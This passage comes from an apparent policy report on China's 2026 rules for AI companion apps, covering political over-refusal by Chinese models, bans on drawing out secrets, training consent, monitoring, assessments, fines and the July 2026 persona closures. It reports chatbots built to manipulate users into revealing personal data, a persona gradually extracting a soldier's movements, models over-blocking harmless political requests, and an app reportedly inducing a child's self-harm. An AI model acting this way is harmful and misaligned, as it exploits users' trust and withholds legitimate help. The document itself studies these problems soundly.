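The Chinese models refused 54 percent of requests to organise support *for* the government and 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests, the three that never declined the task classified such criticism as harmless, in that it organised no one, 95 percent of the time, so the refusals were not due to misunderstanding.

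These results are good evidence of over-blocking, because only the setting changed, but they don't establish that regulation caused it. Liu and colleagues also consider training data and safety training that spills over from other subjects as possible causes. American models also refused more when China was involved, and *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that the American model Llama 3.1, like DeepSeek R1, refused political content that had hardly any harmful intent. That study found no effect of country on refusals, but Liu and colleagues' matched requests are a better test of this. Language matters too, since GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*.

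None of these studies tested companion apps, but an app may inherit its model's behavior. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that DeepSeek R1's censorship carried over to other models trained on its output. This suggests that the censorship is in the model itself and not just in a filter around it.

A persona would also make over-blocking harder to detect. Liu and colleagues found that 23 percent of the Chinese-language political answers they collected avoided the request without refusing it, compared with 2 percent of the English ones. A chatbot without a persona sounds like an official when it does this, but a boyfriend persona can say he'd rather hear about the user's day, and she may take that for affection. Counting refusals would miss this, so a tester would have to raise the same subject with the same persona twice, once about China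 and once about another country, and compare how long the persona stays on it.

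## Secrets, personal information and chat records

Article 8(3) bans services from generating content that coaxes or tricks users into revealing state secrets, work secrets, trade secrets, private matters or personal information. Work secrets are information from government work that is not a state secret but would do some harm if leaked. The draft had a vaguer ban on extracting "classified and sensitive information" (涉密敏感信息), while the final text clearly covers personal information, such as a user's home address, as well as government secrets.

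### Drawing out a secret and hearing a confession

The ban covers what the service generates, so a user who reveals a secret does not breach it. Suppose an engineer at a battery factory tells her persona that the new cell keeps failing in the cold. She may have broken her employment contract, but the persona does not breach the ban if it only consoles her. If it asks what temperature the cell fails at and who supplies the electrolyte, it is drawing out a trade secret.

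Article 8(3) applies whether or not the company wants the information. Chen and Hiniker observed AI companions habitually ending each turn with a question, and this habit can lead users to reveal secrets that nobody at the company asked for.

The wording can also be read too broadly. Latham & Watkins translate the two verbs as "induces or extracts", while シティユーワ法律事務所 render the second as obtaining by fraud. Neither translation requires deceit for the first verb, so an official who read it very literally could object to a persona that asks a new user her name. It would make more sense to ask whether the question fits the conversation the user wanted, and whether the persona invented a reason for asking or kept asking after she declined.

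A trusted persona is a special risk because it can draw out a secret gradually, through questions that seem harmless. A soldier would be alarmed if a stranger asked where his unit was going next month. But a girlfriend persona can ask whether he will be free on their anniversary and, a week later, whether he needs to pack warm clothes. The app can store his answers and combine them into clues about the unit's movements.

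People also reveal more to a chatbot when they use it as a companion. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants revealed personal information in more than 35 percent of their turns when they used ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18 to 20 percent when they used it as an adviser or assistant. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a paper on companions' memory, cites a three-week experiment in which people made deeper disclosures to a chatbot that disclosed things about "itself".

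For *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people with AI partners, about half of them in China. They found that the AI partners sometimes encouraged people to disclose personal details. But some of the people they tried to recruit asked their AI partner whether to take part, and several then declined.

### Experiments with chatbots built to pry

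Two experiments measured how much information a chatbot can extract from users when designed to do so. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people, mostly in Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States, to chat with an ordinary chatbot or one of three designed to draw out personal information. One asked for personal data directly. Another gave the user something useful before asking. The third offered empathy, told short stories about other people and promised confidentiality.

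All three collected far more personal data than the ordinary chatbot. More than 90 percent of the people who talked to them disclosed some, compared with 24 percent of people who got a voluntary form instead. The empathetic chatbot collected fewer items than the other two, although the paper's summary calls its approach the most effective. But people trusted it as much as the ordinary chatbot and rarely lied to it. Of the 40 confirmed cases of fake data, 33 came from users of the two blunter chatbots, four from users of the empathetic one and three from users of the ordinary one.

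*Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Chinese in which 84 participants asked chatbots for help with study, work and everyday life. Every chatbot secretly tried to draw out private information, but only some used persuasive strategies. When the chatbots sought one specific type of information, those that used these strategies obtained it in 61.7 percent of conversations, compared with 20.2 percent for the others (elsewhere the paper gives the second figure as 32.7 percent). Participants rated the chatbots that used these strategies as more empathetic and trustworthy. One student seeking advice on exam revision gave away a phone number to receive "personalized reminders". Another participant noticed the danger when a chatbot tried to get an identity card number.

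Neither experiment involved a companion, and participants had no existing bond with the chatbot. A bond of several months would probably make prying easier, though users would likely keep some of their guard up. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026) found that people who felt safe with their companion still kept adjusting what they told it. The experiments show that inspectors can't rely on complaints to enforce Article 8(3), because the users who gave the most honest answers had noticed little wrong. They can't show that any Chinese app pries on purpose.

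### What Article 16 requires

Article 16 governs what the company may do with information a user has disclosed. The table compares the article with the corresponding provisions of the CAC's draft.

| | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Encryption, access control, security audits | Encryption, access control and similar measures |
| Giving chats to third parties | Only with the rights holder's clear consent or a basis in law | The same |
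| Giving away data from minor mode | Guardian's separate consent as well | No extra condition |
| Options for users | Delete chats | Copy or delete chats |
| Guardian's right to have a minor's chats deleted | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Training that needs separate consent | On any interaction data | On interaction data that is the user's sensitive personal information |

Article 16 also obliges providers to implement "data property rights" in accordance with the law, without settling who owns a conversation.

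Sharing requires the consent of the "rights holder", who isn't always the user. If a user tells an AI persona about a friend's unpatented invention, the friend may have rights in that part of the chat. Latham & Watkins's summary mentions only the user's consent.

The rule on third parties also raises the question of whether contractors count as third parties. A small company that runs a companion app on a rented model sends every message to the model's supplier, and Maoxiang's 2025 privacy policy allowed outside firms to review content. The Personal Information Protection Law distinguishes a contractor that handles data on a company's instructions from a business that receives it for its own purposes. If Article 16 follows that distinction, companies can rent a model as long as the supplier doesn't use the chats for its own purposes.

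A provider that calls an emergency contact under Article 13 also needs a legal basis for revealing what the user wrote. The exception in Article 16 refers to "law", and the Measures are only a departmental rule, so Article 13 may not be enough. But the Personal Information Protection Law allows companies to handle personal information without consent when necessary to protect someone's life, health or property in an emergency. Under that law, a provider could give a mother the facts she needs to find her son, but not a year of his chats.

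### How much of an intimate chat is sensitive

Article 28 of the Personal Information Protection Law defines sensitive personal information as information that, if leaked or used illegally, could easily harm people's dignity or endanger them or their property. Its examples are biometrics, religious belief, specific identities, health, financial accounts, whereabouts and any personal information about a child under 14. The list is not exhaustive, and a 2024 guide by the standards committee TC260 adds other types, including sexual orientation and sex life.

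Here is how the definition might apply to messages that one woman sends her persona:

| Message | Sensitive personal information? |
|---|---|
| "Noodles again tonight" | No |
| "I've been on antidepressants since March" | Yes, health |
| "I feel so alone" | Probably not on its own |
| "I think I prefer women" | Yes, according to the guide |
| "Leaving work now, home by seven" | Hardly once, but a year of such messages records her movements |
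| "My sister had an abortion" | Yes, but it is her sister's |

The persona's replies can also reveal personal information. If the company removes a user's message about antidepressants but keeps the reply "Did you remember your tablets?", a reader can still tell that the user takes medication.

If a user tells a chatbot about a sister's abortion, Article 16's training rule does not protect that information, because it covers only the user's own sensitive information. The Personal Information Protection Law still protects the sister. The user cannot consent for her, and the company has no way to ask her, so it should leave the message out of its training data.

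Judging one message at a time also misses what a long conversation reveals. Under the TC260 guide, companies should consider whether ordinary pieces of information become sensitive in combination. Six months of chat with a virtual boyfriend, taken as a whole, would then nearly always count as sensitive, and the final rule would have nearly the same effect as the draft's for companion apps. Companies will prefer to sort single messages, since that lets them train on the message about noodles and much else. The combined approach fits the purpose of the law better, because a leaked archive would harm the woman far more than any one line from it.

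Sorting is also unreliable. Suppose 100,000 messages are sensitive and a filter finds 95 percent of them. The other 5,000 still end up in the training data. A company that trains without separate consent would need a filter that almost never fails.

### Consent for training

Singer and Sheehan had identified the draft's consent rule as one of the rules most likely to be softened. Chinese standards let companies train on users' data by default if users can opt out, but the draft would have required companies to get consent before training on any conversation. Regulators kept that requirement only for sensitive information.

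Some accounts of the final text miss this limit or the exception for consent. 段, 王 and colleagues say separate consent is needed for data used to train human-like models in general, which is closer to the draft. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, reports a ban on training with sensitive data but does not mention that users can consent to such training.

Either way, companies had to change their practices. *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the 2025 privacy policies and terms of service of Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao. The documents for all three apps allowed the companies to train on what users wrote. Maoxiang users could refuse through a setting or by contacting the company, Zhumengdao users could refuse only by contacting the company, and Xingye's documents offered no way to refuse.

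Under Chinese law, separate consent means that the company asks about this use specifically, not just in its general terms. This solves only part of the problem because, as Zhan, Xu and colleagues point out, users consent at registration, before they have grown attached and before they know what they will confide. A woman who ticks the box on her first evening may expect to talk about noodles, and by the time she writes about antidepressants, she has forgotten what she agreed to. If she later withdraws her consent, the company can't easily remove what a model has already learned.

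A company could ask the user for permission again after a month, with examples of the data it would use. It should not have the persona ask. A user would find it hard to refuse an AI boyfriend who asks, "Will you help me understand you better?", and asking that way would arguably be emotional manipulation.

### Monitoring and privacy

The Measures also give providers reasons to read the conversations they must protect. Article 13 requires them to identify users in danger, Article 14 to identify minors, and Article 18 to warn users when they discover that those users are becoming dependent. Articles 13 and 14 also require providers to protect privacy and personal information when identifying these users, but don't specify how much reading is acceptable. The draft had explicitly required providers to be able to assess users' emotions and dependence. The final text dropped that sentence but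 kept duties that are hard to perform without such an assessment.

Monitoring also creates new sensitive information about users. A woman may never have written the word "depressed", but the company's records now contain a score suggesting that she is, and that score is itself health information. A sales team could use it to identify who is least likely to refuse an upgrade. Article 16's access controls should prevent the sales team from seeing it.

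Processing chats on the user's phone would keep the most information private. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) describes a support chatbot that runs entirely offline on a phone and gives out helpline numbers in serious cases. A companion app built this way could send the provider a one-line alert when someone is in danger and keep the conversation on the phone. But a model that fits on a phone is usually weaker than one in a data centre. If the companion runs on the company's servers, moving only the danger check to the phone protects little, because the company still receives every message.

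Keeping chat records only briefly is simpler, but users want a companion that remembers them, and short retention conflicts with the provider's safety duties because some dangers show only over time, as in Adam Raine's case. A provider could delete its monitoring copy of the text after a day and keep only a count of alerts, though it would then have less evidence when a user disputes them. The companion's memory could stay separate, under the user's control.

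Article 10 requires providers to keep network logs as the law prescribes, and the Cybersecurity Law sets a minimum of six months. Zhan, Xu and colleagues found that Maoxiang and Zhumengdao cited such duties in their rules on deletion. But a log that doesn't contain a message can still record that it arrived at 23:10 and triggered an alert, so this duty is a weak justification for keeping chats that a user has deleted.

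A narrow classifier is a program that answers one question, such as whether a message suggests a mental health crisis, and does not build a profile of the user's moods. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) compares one with general safety filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA. A narrow classifier must still process every message, but employees don't need to see the ones it does not flag. Messages in the paper's purpose-made test set averaged 18 words, so good results on it would say little about whether the classifier can detect hints that depend on earlier conversations, as in Sewell Setzer's case.

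The three duties justify different degrees of intrusion. Automatically scanning chats for signs of suicide risk is justified because it may save a life. Scanning them for signs of dependence is harder to justify, because it leads only to a reminder that the companion is AI, which the user already knows. Providers could look for dependence in patterns of use instead, which requires only timestamps. To identify minors, a minor mode set on the whole phone is less intrusive than searching chats for mentions of homework.

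### Copying the chats and moving the persona

The final text added a right to copy chats, which some users want. Eleven of the people Ma and colleagues interviewed stressed the importance of preserving the memory of their relationship, and many had saved screenshots or whole chat histories. But only four of the 14 platforms the researchers reviewed in the summer of 2025 allowed a full export.

A persona depends on its description, its voice and the company's model as well as the chats, so a copy of the chats would not preserve all of it. Article 16 covers interaction data, which should include what the app has remembered from the user's conversations but is unlikely to include the model or a description that another user wrote. One woman in the interviews lost her AI partner when the character's creator sold it. A right to copy would have let her keep their conversations but given her no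 claim to the character.

Article 45 of the Personal Information Protection Law comes closer to a right to move, because it lets people have their personal information transferred to another company under conditions that the CAC sets. Regulations in force since January 2025 require, among other things, that the transfer be technically feasible and not harm other people's rights. Article 45 could cover a user's messages and perhaps the app's notes about her, but not a singer's cloned voice. The Measures do not prescribe a file format, so a company could hand over two years of conversation as thousands of images that no other app can easily read.

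Users who have a good copy of the old description and chats can still rebuild a persona by giving them to another model. One man whom Ma and colleagues interviewed had moved his partner to a new platform but kept everything on the old one because "that body is still part of her in a way". Doubao's export of chats in July 2026 gave its users similar material. Anyone who uploads such a file gives a second company everything the first one held, including the sister's abortion. A copy left on a shared laptop also lacks the encryption that Article 16 requires of the provider.

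## Safety assessments, filings, tiered supervision and penalties

Regulators learn how companion apps treat their users mainly from the companies' own reports. Each provider assesses its own service and sends the result to its provincial internet regulator. It also registers its algorithm with the CAC, and app stores check that the paperwork exists. If something goes wrong, officials can summon the company's head, order changes, stop the service or impose a fine.

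### Supervision by class and level

Article 3 sets the principle that supervision should be "inclusive and prudent" and proceed by class and level. 董 and 汪 explain that "inclusive and prudent" means regulators should learn enough about a new technology to close the gap with the companies that make it, and should match their strictness to the actual risk. Supervision by class and level, or tiered supervision, means treating different kinds of service differently and the dangerous ones more strictly.

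But no article defines the classes or levels, so a company can't look up which tier its app belongs to. The 2023 rules on generative AI contain the same formula, also in Article 3. 董 and 汪 list the missing detail as a weakness of the Measures and warn that grading without sound criteria may become a formality.

What the Measures do have is a set of differences scattered over many articles:

| What matters | What changes |
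|---|---|
| Type of service | The Measures don't apply without sustained emotional interaction |
| The user's age | Minors get a minor mode and no virtual intimate relationships; older people get guidance and warnings |
| The user's condition | Extreme emotion calls for a calming reply, clear danger for intervention and a call to a contact |
| Number of users | A large service must assess its safety again |
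| Risk in the service | A major risk obliges the provider to restrict or stop the service |
| Harm done | Harm to life or health raises the fine |

A service that crosses a user threshold must submit another report but generally takes on no stricter duties. The main exception is Article 9, which requires content-management staff and technology suited to the service's type, size and users. The same article requires every provider to have systems for auditing algorithms, reviewing ethics, managing content, securing data and handling emergencies. Even a two-person provider with 300 users needs all of these, though a few pages of written procedures and an emergency phone number answered at night would presumably be enough.

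A product's design has even less effect on how it is assessed. A persona that wakes people with a joke every morning and one that plays a jealous husband for five hours a night go through the same assessment if both count as human-like interactive services. Tiers would be most useful for distinguishing between products like these.

董 and 汪 propose the user questionnaire as part of a wider scheme modelled on finance, where firms must match investments to the risk a customer can bear. A provider would grade its functions and its users. Users at high risk with nobody to look after them would lose the most immersive functions, and in some cases the provider would switch such functions off entirely. Users at some risk but with sound judgement would get time limits or stronger warnings, and everyone else would get the ordinary safeguards. The provider would retest users when their behaviour changed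 sharply, and a human would review objections.

This would give Article 3 some content, but it would require companies to assess their customers' mental states. A user who badly wants to keep her companion could also easily give false answers on a questionnaire. Grading only the functions would avoid both problems. Features such as calls started by the persona or paid intimacy could carry extra duties, whoever uses them.

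### What triggers an assessment

Under Article 22, a provider must assess the safety of its service and file a report when:

- it launches a human-like interactive service or adds a related function;
- new technology changes the service in a major way;
- the service has at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- the service carries risks that may affect national security, the public interest or the like;
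- another circumstance arises that the CAC and other departments have specified.

An internet regulator at provincial level or above can also order an assessment at any time.

Launching a service is enough to require a safety assessment report, so small services are not exempt, and a provider owes its first report before it has any users. This is easy to miss. Latham & Watkins list launch among the triggers, but their closing advice tells only providers that meet the user thresholds to start preparing reports.

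The number of registered users accumulates and includes people who tried the app only once, while the number of monthly users rises and falls. Meeting either threshold is enough, so an app with 1.2 million registered users is covered even if only 40,000 people still chat with it each month.

The CAC's draft also required an assessment when a service posed risks to the rights and interests of individuals or lacked safety measures. The final text drops both triggers, so the suicide of one user doesn't clearly oblige the provider to assess its service again, unless officials treat the death as a matter of public interest or order an assessment. Officials can only do so if they hear of the death. Article 24 requires a provider that finds a major safety risk to restrict or stop the service and keep records, but not to report the risk to the authorities.

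Article 22 sets no deadline for the safety assessment report. Latham & Watkins understands it to be due before launch, and the app-store check in practice requires this for most apps. For the other triggers, the closest guide is the CAC's 2018 rules on services that can sway public opinion, which require a report before a launch or a new function and within 30 working days of most other triggers. A careful company would follow the same deadlines.

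### What the report covers

Article 23 lists the matters on which the provider must concentrate:

- its safety measures;
- its handling of training data;
- how it identifies users in extreme situations, responds and intervenes;
- the number of users, the time they spend and their ages;
- its protections for minors and older people;
- its handling of appeals, complaints and reports from the public;
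- its correction of major risks that it found itself or that regulators pointed out;
- other important matters.

Emotional dependence still has no separate heading in the safety assessment, a gap that Just Security criticises. The draft strengthens this criticism because it required providers to assess how they had carried out its Articles 8 to 20, which included duties to check how dependent users were, warn them and let them leave. The regulators removed this coverage of dependence from the final version.

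A provincial office could still require providers to address overreliance under the first heading, since Article 10 lists warnings of overreliance among the safety capabilities that every provider must have. A company might answer only that it has a pop-up, which would reveal little, as would a figure for average time spent. If nine users chat for ten minutes a day and a tenth chats for five hours, the average is only 39 minutes. A regulator should instead ask what share of users spend more than three hours a day, how many received a dependence warning, and whether they used the app less afterwards.

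Complaints are another source, and Article 21 requires providers to accept them from the public as well as from users. A mother can therefore report an app her adult son can't stop using. This helps because people who are happily dependent on a companion rarely complain themselves.

The assessment remains the company's own account. No outside assessor has to confirm it, although the provincial regulator shares the report with other departments.

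### One start-up, three reports

For example, a start-up in Chengdu that releases a companion app would file its first assessment with Sichuan's internet regulator at launch, when the section on users can contain little more than forecasts. If the app reached 80,000 monthly users within three months, it would still be below the threshold, and the company would not have to file anything further.

Then the start-up adds voice calls. These are a new way of providing companionship, so they surely count as a related function, and the start-up must assess the service again. The new report needs to cover whether the system can tell that a caller is crying, whether it speaks the two-hour reminder aloud, since a caller with the phone at her ear won't see a pop-up, and whether the call ends when she says she has to go. If the calls run on a new speech model, the trigger for major technical change may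 apply too, but one report can cover both triggers.

Not every change to an app adds a function. A new background colour needs no report, and one more persona in a catalogue of hundreds presumably doesn't either, but adding romantic partners to an app that had offered only friends would need one. Large platforms change something almost every week, so how much work Article 22 creates for them depends heavily on how officials interpret "related functions".

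Two months later the app passes 100,000 monthly users. The provider must now do a third assessment, even if the product hasn't changed. Article 22 doesn't cover what happens if the number falls to 97,000 and climbs back. Read literally, the duty applies whenever the number is at or above 100,000, so the provider would have to keep assessing indefinitely. Latham & Watkins's wording, "upon reaching", is more workable and suggests one report, for the first crossing. If the app launches voice calls within a few weeks of the crossing, a sensible regulator would accept a single report on both.

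If the start-up skips the report on voice calls, the provincial regulator must order it under Article 27 to carry out the assessment by a deadline, and may inspect its premises. The start-up doesn't face an immediate fine.

### Filings and yearly reviews

The algorithm filing is a separate procedure that Article 26 adopts from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The provider must update its entry when the algorithm changes and cancel it when the service closes. Internet regulators check the filed material every year. If the Chengdu start-up adds voice calls, it may therefore have to update its filing as well as complete a new assessment.

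It is less clear whether every companion app must file. 解, 任 and 周 explain that the 2022 rules require filing only from services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A private chat between a user and a persona hardly does either, though an app with public character rankings and comment pages might. Article 26 could require all providers to file, or only those that the older rules already covered. Latham & Watkins lean towards the narrower reading, since they advise updating a filing "where a provider is required" to have one. Filing is safer, because an app store may ask for it anyway.

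Provincial regulators review the assessment reports on paper once a year and check the facts. The draft required them to inspect and audit a company on site whenever they thought it necessary. The final text makes inspection optional and drops the audit. The Measures do not require a provider to wait for approval of its report before it opens the service, so the system is closer to a tax return than to a licence. Regulators can spot a missing section by reading a report, but they would need to try the app to find out whether the report is true.

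The app-store checks under Article 25 give even small developers a strong reason to file. But stores check only whether a report exists, and a companion service that runs on an ordinary website doesn't need an app store.

The ethics procedures that ten departments issued in spring 2026 also require outside experts to review certain AI projects after the company's own review. These include systems that combine human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. 段, 王 and colleagues think that human-like AI may well fall on that list. They note that a product can skip the expert review if it has already gone through a filing or approval that makes ethics a condition. It is doubtful that the Measures meet this requirement, because Article 23 doesn't mention ethics and nobody approves the report. Small companies without an ethics committee can use outside service centres.

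Article 31 requires services to also follow the rules of any other field they operate in. For example, an AI companion that treats depression must satisfy the health authorities, and one that recommends funds must satisfy the financial authorities.

### Summonses and penalties

Article 29 lets officials summon a company's legal representative or the person in charge when they find a fairly large safety risk or when an incident has occurred. A summons carries no fine, but the company must fix the problems officials raise. Regulators had already used summonses for companion apps before the Measures existed. 董 and 汪 cite Chinese media reports from June 2025 about a summons over AI chat software, including the app Zhumengdao, which had reportedly induced a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist.

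The penalties in Article 30 rise in steps. The draft had no fines at all.

| Situation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A statute or administrative regulation covers the violation | The penalty in that law |
| No such law covers it | A warning or public criticism and an order to correct the fault by a deadline; officials may also suspend new registrations or other services |
| The provider refuses to correct it, or the case is serious | An order to stop the service; officials may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
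| The violation endangered life or health and caused harm | A fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan |

シティユーワ法律事務所's translation preserves a difference that summaries tend to lose. The smaller fine is optional, while the larger one is not.

The fines are low because the Measures are ministry rules, so their size is little evidence of how seriously the regulators take dependence. In a 2021 notice, the State Council limited the fines that ministries can create in their own rules to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where a violation endangers life, health or financial security and has caused harm. Higher fines need its approval. The maximum fines in Article 30 equal these limits.

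Statutes allow far more:

| Law | Example of a violation | Highest fine for the company |
|---|---|---|
| The Measures | Making users dependent | 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if someone's life or health suffered |
| Data Security Law | Poor security that leads to a large leak of chats | 2 million yuan |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026 | Failing to stop the spread of banned content, with especially serious consequences | 10 million yuan |
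| Personal Information Protection Law | Training a model on users' health details without consent | 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover |

The duties that are new in the Measures therefore carry the smallest fines. A company that trains its model on a user's remarks about antidepressants without her consent risks a fine of up to 50 million yuan. The fine for designing a persona to make her give up her friends is at most 100,000 yuan, because no statute obviously applies.

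段, 王 and colleagues mention that Italy's data protection authority fined the companion app Replika 5 million euros (around 40 million yuan). That is about 200 times the highest fine in the Measures. The fairer comparison is with the Personal Information Protection Law, whose maximum fine is higher than the Italian one.

For most companies, an order to stop is a greater threat than a fine. Alien Chat, the app in the Shanghai criminal case, took in 3.63 million yuan over roughly ten months, or about 12,000 yuan a day. The highest fine, 200,000 yuan, would have cost it about 17 days of income. The fine would matter little to a larger app, since 8,000 subscribers paying Maoxiang's price of 25 yuan a month bring in that amount every month. An order to stop cuts off all income while it lasts, and users who have found another companion may not return.

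Suspending a service takes the companion away from users who did nothing wrong. If the provider can't give them the advance notice that Article 20 requires, it only has to publish an announcement promptly. A freeze on new registrations would often be the better measure, since it hurts a company that needs to grow but lets existing users keep their companion while the company corrects the fault. Officials can impose a freeze at the first step of enforcement, before the company has refused an order.

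### Technical standards and the sandbox

The first actual tiers may come from the standards committee TC260. It is preparing a standard on basic security requirements for human-like services, according to *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The standard will have basic and enhanced levels and will cover data security, content safety and risk management. Unlike the existing generative AI standard, it will be mandatory.

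The committee's working group on AI security discussed the proposal at a meeting in Zhuhai that ended on 3 April 2026, a week before the final Measures came out. Its members disagreed about many issues that the Measures also leave open, including overreliance on AI, child protection and the controls users should have for deleting a companion's memory. Some found the classification too coarse. SESEC doesn't report which services would have to meet the enhanced level. The number of users would be the simplest criterion, but it would exclude a small app built around jealousy and paid intimacy.

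The group then had to revise the text to fit the final Measures, and its leaders expected approval in April 2027. On that timetable, the Measures will have applied for about nine months before the standard appears. The standard may not bind companies until autumn 2027 if it takes effect six months after publication, as the national standard on generative AI did.

Other guidance has come sooner. The Cyber Security Association of China (2025), an industry body, published *网络安全技术 向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引*, a guide to offering generative AI to minors, which took effect in December 2025. ByteDance's Douyin, Alibaba and MiniMax helped write it. TC260 released a draft national standard on AI involving minors on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 16 August, according to USITO's *TC260's Five National Standards for Public Comments* (2026), a notice from an American technology trade group. On 24 August,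 TC260 issued a guideline for individual users, which USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* summarises as advice on getting AI services from legitimate sources and knowing their limits. These texts concern AI in general, so providers still have to decide for themselves when a user counts as dependent.

On the day the Measures took effect, Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the state institute for electronics standards, acknowledged that work remained unfinished. He said the next steps were to refine supervision, coordinate the departments better and produce the supporting standards. He also encouraged providers to test their products on AI sandbox platforms, but did not name one that was ready for them.

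Article 28 has the CAC and other departments promote the building of a sandbox platform, a closed environment for trying out products, and encourages providers to connect to it for innovation and safety tests. The article sets no timetable, entry conditions or list of tests. 董 and 汪 see the sandbox as a controlled space for trial and error. In other fields, regulators often relax some rules for participants in such spaces, but Article 28 doesn't relax any. A company that tests a persona there on simulated users doesn't need an exemption, because it isn't yet serving the public. If it invites a thousand real people to try the persona, the Measures apply in full, including the duty to file an assessment at launch.

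## What companies and regulators did around 15 July 2026

Three of China's largest internet companies removed AI personas from their general chatbots in the about two weeks before the Measures took effect. Tencent removed them from Yuanbao on 30 June 2026. ByteDance told Doubao's users on 3 July that its personas would close on 15 July, and Alibaba sent a similar notice to Qwen's users on 4 July. NetEase Cloud Music closed its companion app Miaoshi on 14 July, according to The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone*.

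Alibaba closed Qwen's personas in two steps. According to its notice, "humanlike interactive agents" and user-made ones would close first, and all other personas five days later (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Are we human*, South China Morning Post).

| | Doubao | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to users | 3 July | 4 July |
| Human-like and user-made personas close | 15 July | 10 July |
| All other personas close | 15 July | 15 July |
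| Old chats after the closure | Readable until 15 October | No access |

TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) attributes the three-month archive to both apps, but only Doubao's notice offered it. On the afternoon of 15 July, 程 could still open the persona pages in both apps and use the recommended characters, although Doubao no longer let anyone create a new one. By the evening, Doubao's persona tab was gone.

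### What users could keep

ByteDance advised Doubao's users to take screenshots or export text through the app's sharing function, but offered no way to export a whole history at once. One user told 刘 and colleagues that she had tens of thousands of messages from more than a year of chat and would have to scroll through and tick them one by one. Selecting 30,000 messages at two seconds each would take nearly 17 hours. The Associated Press's *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a woman who cried for days over losing her AI boyfriend, with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words of messages.

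ByteDance also pointed users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Sixth Tone wrote that users had three months to move their data there, and 刘 and colleagues wrote that part of the data could be moved. But the notice, as 程 reports it, offered only the chance to create new personas and start new conversations in Maoxiang. According to every account that addresses it, a persona's memory could not be moved. Users could re-enter a persona's description, but the new persona would know nothing from their earlier conversations until they told it again.

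It is also unclear what happened to Doubao's data after 15 October, as no later report confirms that ByteDance deleted it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, cite a Chinese news site's report that ByteDance would permanently delete the data. In its notice, the company promised only to handle the data under Doubao's privacy policy, after which nobody could view or recover it in the app. The best reason to expect deletion is the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires a company to delete personal information when it stops providing the service, with exceptions such as a legal retention period.

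Article 16 of the final Measures requires providers to let users copy their chats, contrary to The Next Web's report that the Measures give users no right to take their data with them. But Article 16 took effect on 15 July, five days after Alibaba closed Qwen's user-made personas. Those users would have had to know about and rely on the general right to copy personal information under the older law.

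Article 20 of the Measures requires advance notice of closures, but it was not yet in force when the companies gave 12 days' notice for Doubao and six for Qwen's human-like personas.

### Why the chatbots closed exempt tools too

Doubao and Qwen closed all their personas, including the study and work tools that the Measures exempt and the AI partners that the Measures still allow adults to have. A user called Li Ziyi complained to China Newsweek that the companies had not distinguished between adults and minors or between good and bad content.

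A ByteDance employee gave 刘 and colleagues the fullest explanation from inside a company. Doubao had a huge number of user-made personas with very different purposes, and the employee thought the company could hardly review them all before and during use, as the rules required. The employee saw closing the feature before the deadline as the cheapest way to avoid the risk.

The Next Web reports that by 2024, Doubao's 26 million monthly users had made more than 8 million personas. Reading 8 million descriptions at one minute each would take about 133,000 hours, or a year's work for about 67 people. Doubao's audience has since grown nearly fifteenfold, but ByteDance has not updated its count of personas.

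Reading descriptions wouldn't have been enough anyway, because users can turn practical tools into romantic partners. The employee's example was a speaking-practice persona that some users had coaxed into a romance, though its description might still mention only pronunciation. To detect this, ByteDance would have to monitor conversations, including those of users who really are practising English.

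The lawyer He Qianggao described a third difficulty to 刘 and colleagues. Ordinary generative AI and human-like services follow different rules, so a chatbot that offers both needs two compliance systems. For example, it needs an emergency contact from a user talking to a virtual girlfriend but not from one asking a homework question. The lawyer called physically separating the two services "the cleanest solution at present" and cited Doubao and Maoxiang as a model for other companies.

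These are good reasons to close user-made personas, but weaker reasons to close a company's own tools. Alibaba had many official personas in Qwen and could have kept a few dozen it had written and tested itself. The employee also made the law sound stricter than it is, because Article 22 requires an assessment of the service, not of each persona. A week before the deadline, Cui reported that Huang Wenhong, the researcher at the state institute for the information industry, expected platforms to keep user-made personas and review them more strictly before publication.

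The closures did not remove all of the risk, because people can still confide in Doubao every night in its ordinary chat window, and the Measures may cover that use too.

### The commercial reasons

The big companies made little money from personas. People in the industry told China Newsweek that personas were a side feature with few users at these companies, so taking on more compliance costs for them made no sense. Liu Dingding, an internet commentator interviewed by Ma and Zhang, also thought the companies wanted to spend less on businesses with limited commercial prospects.

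Costs had risen too. The employee of Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, told 刘 and colleagues that when companions only exchanged text, 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) cost a few tens of yuan. Companies were happy to offer free chat in return for conversations to train their models on. By 2026 personas also used voice and images, which cost far more. The Measures made this exchange even less attractive by requiring separate consent for training on users' sensitive information.

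Compliance adds to companies' costs. The founder who closed a companion company in 2025 said costs would jump because the new rules required several layers of content filtering plus human reviewers. That company had about 100,000 monthly users, most of them abroad, and its subscription revenue roughly covered its advertising but not its engineers' pay.

### How far the rules were the cause

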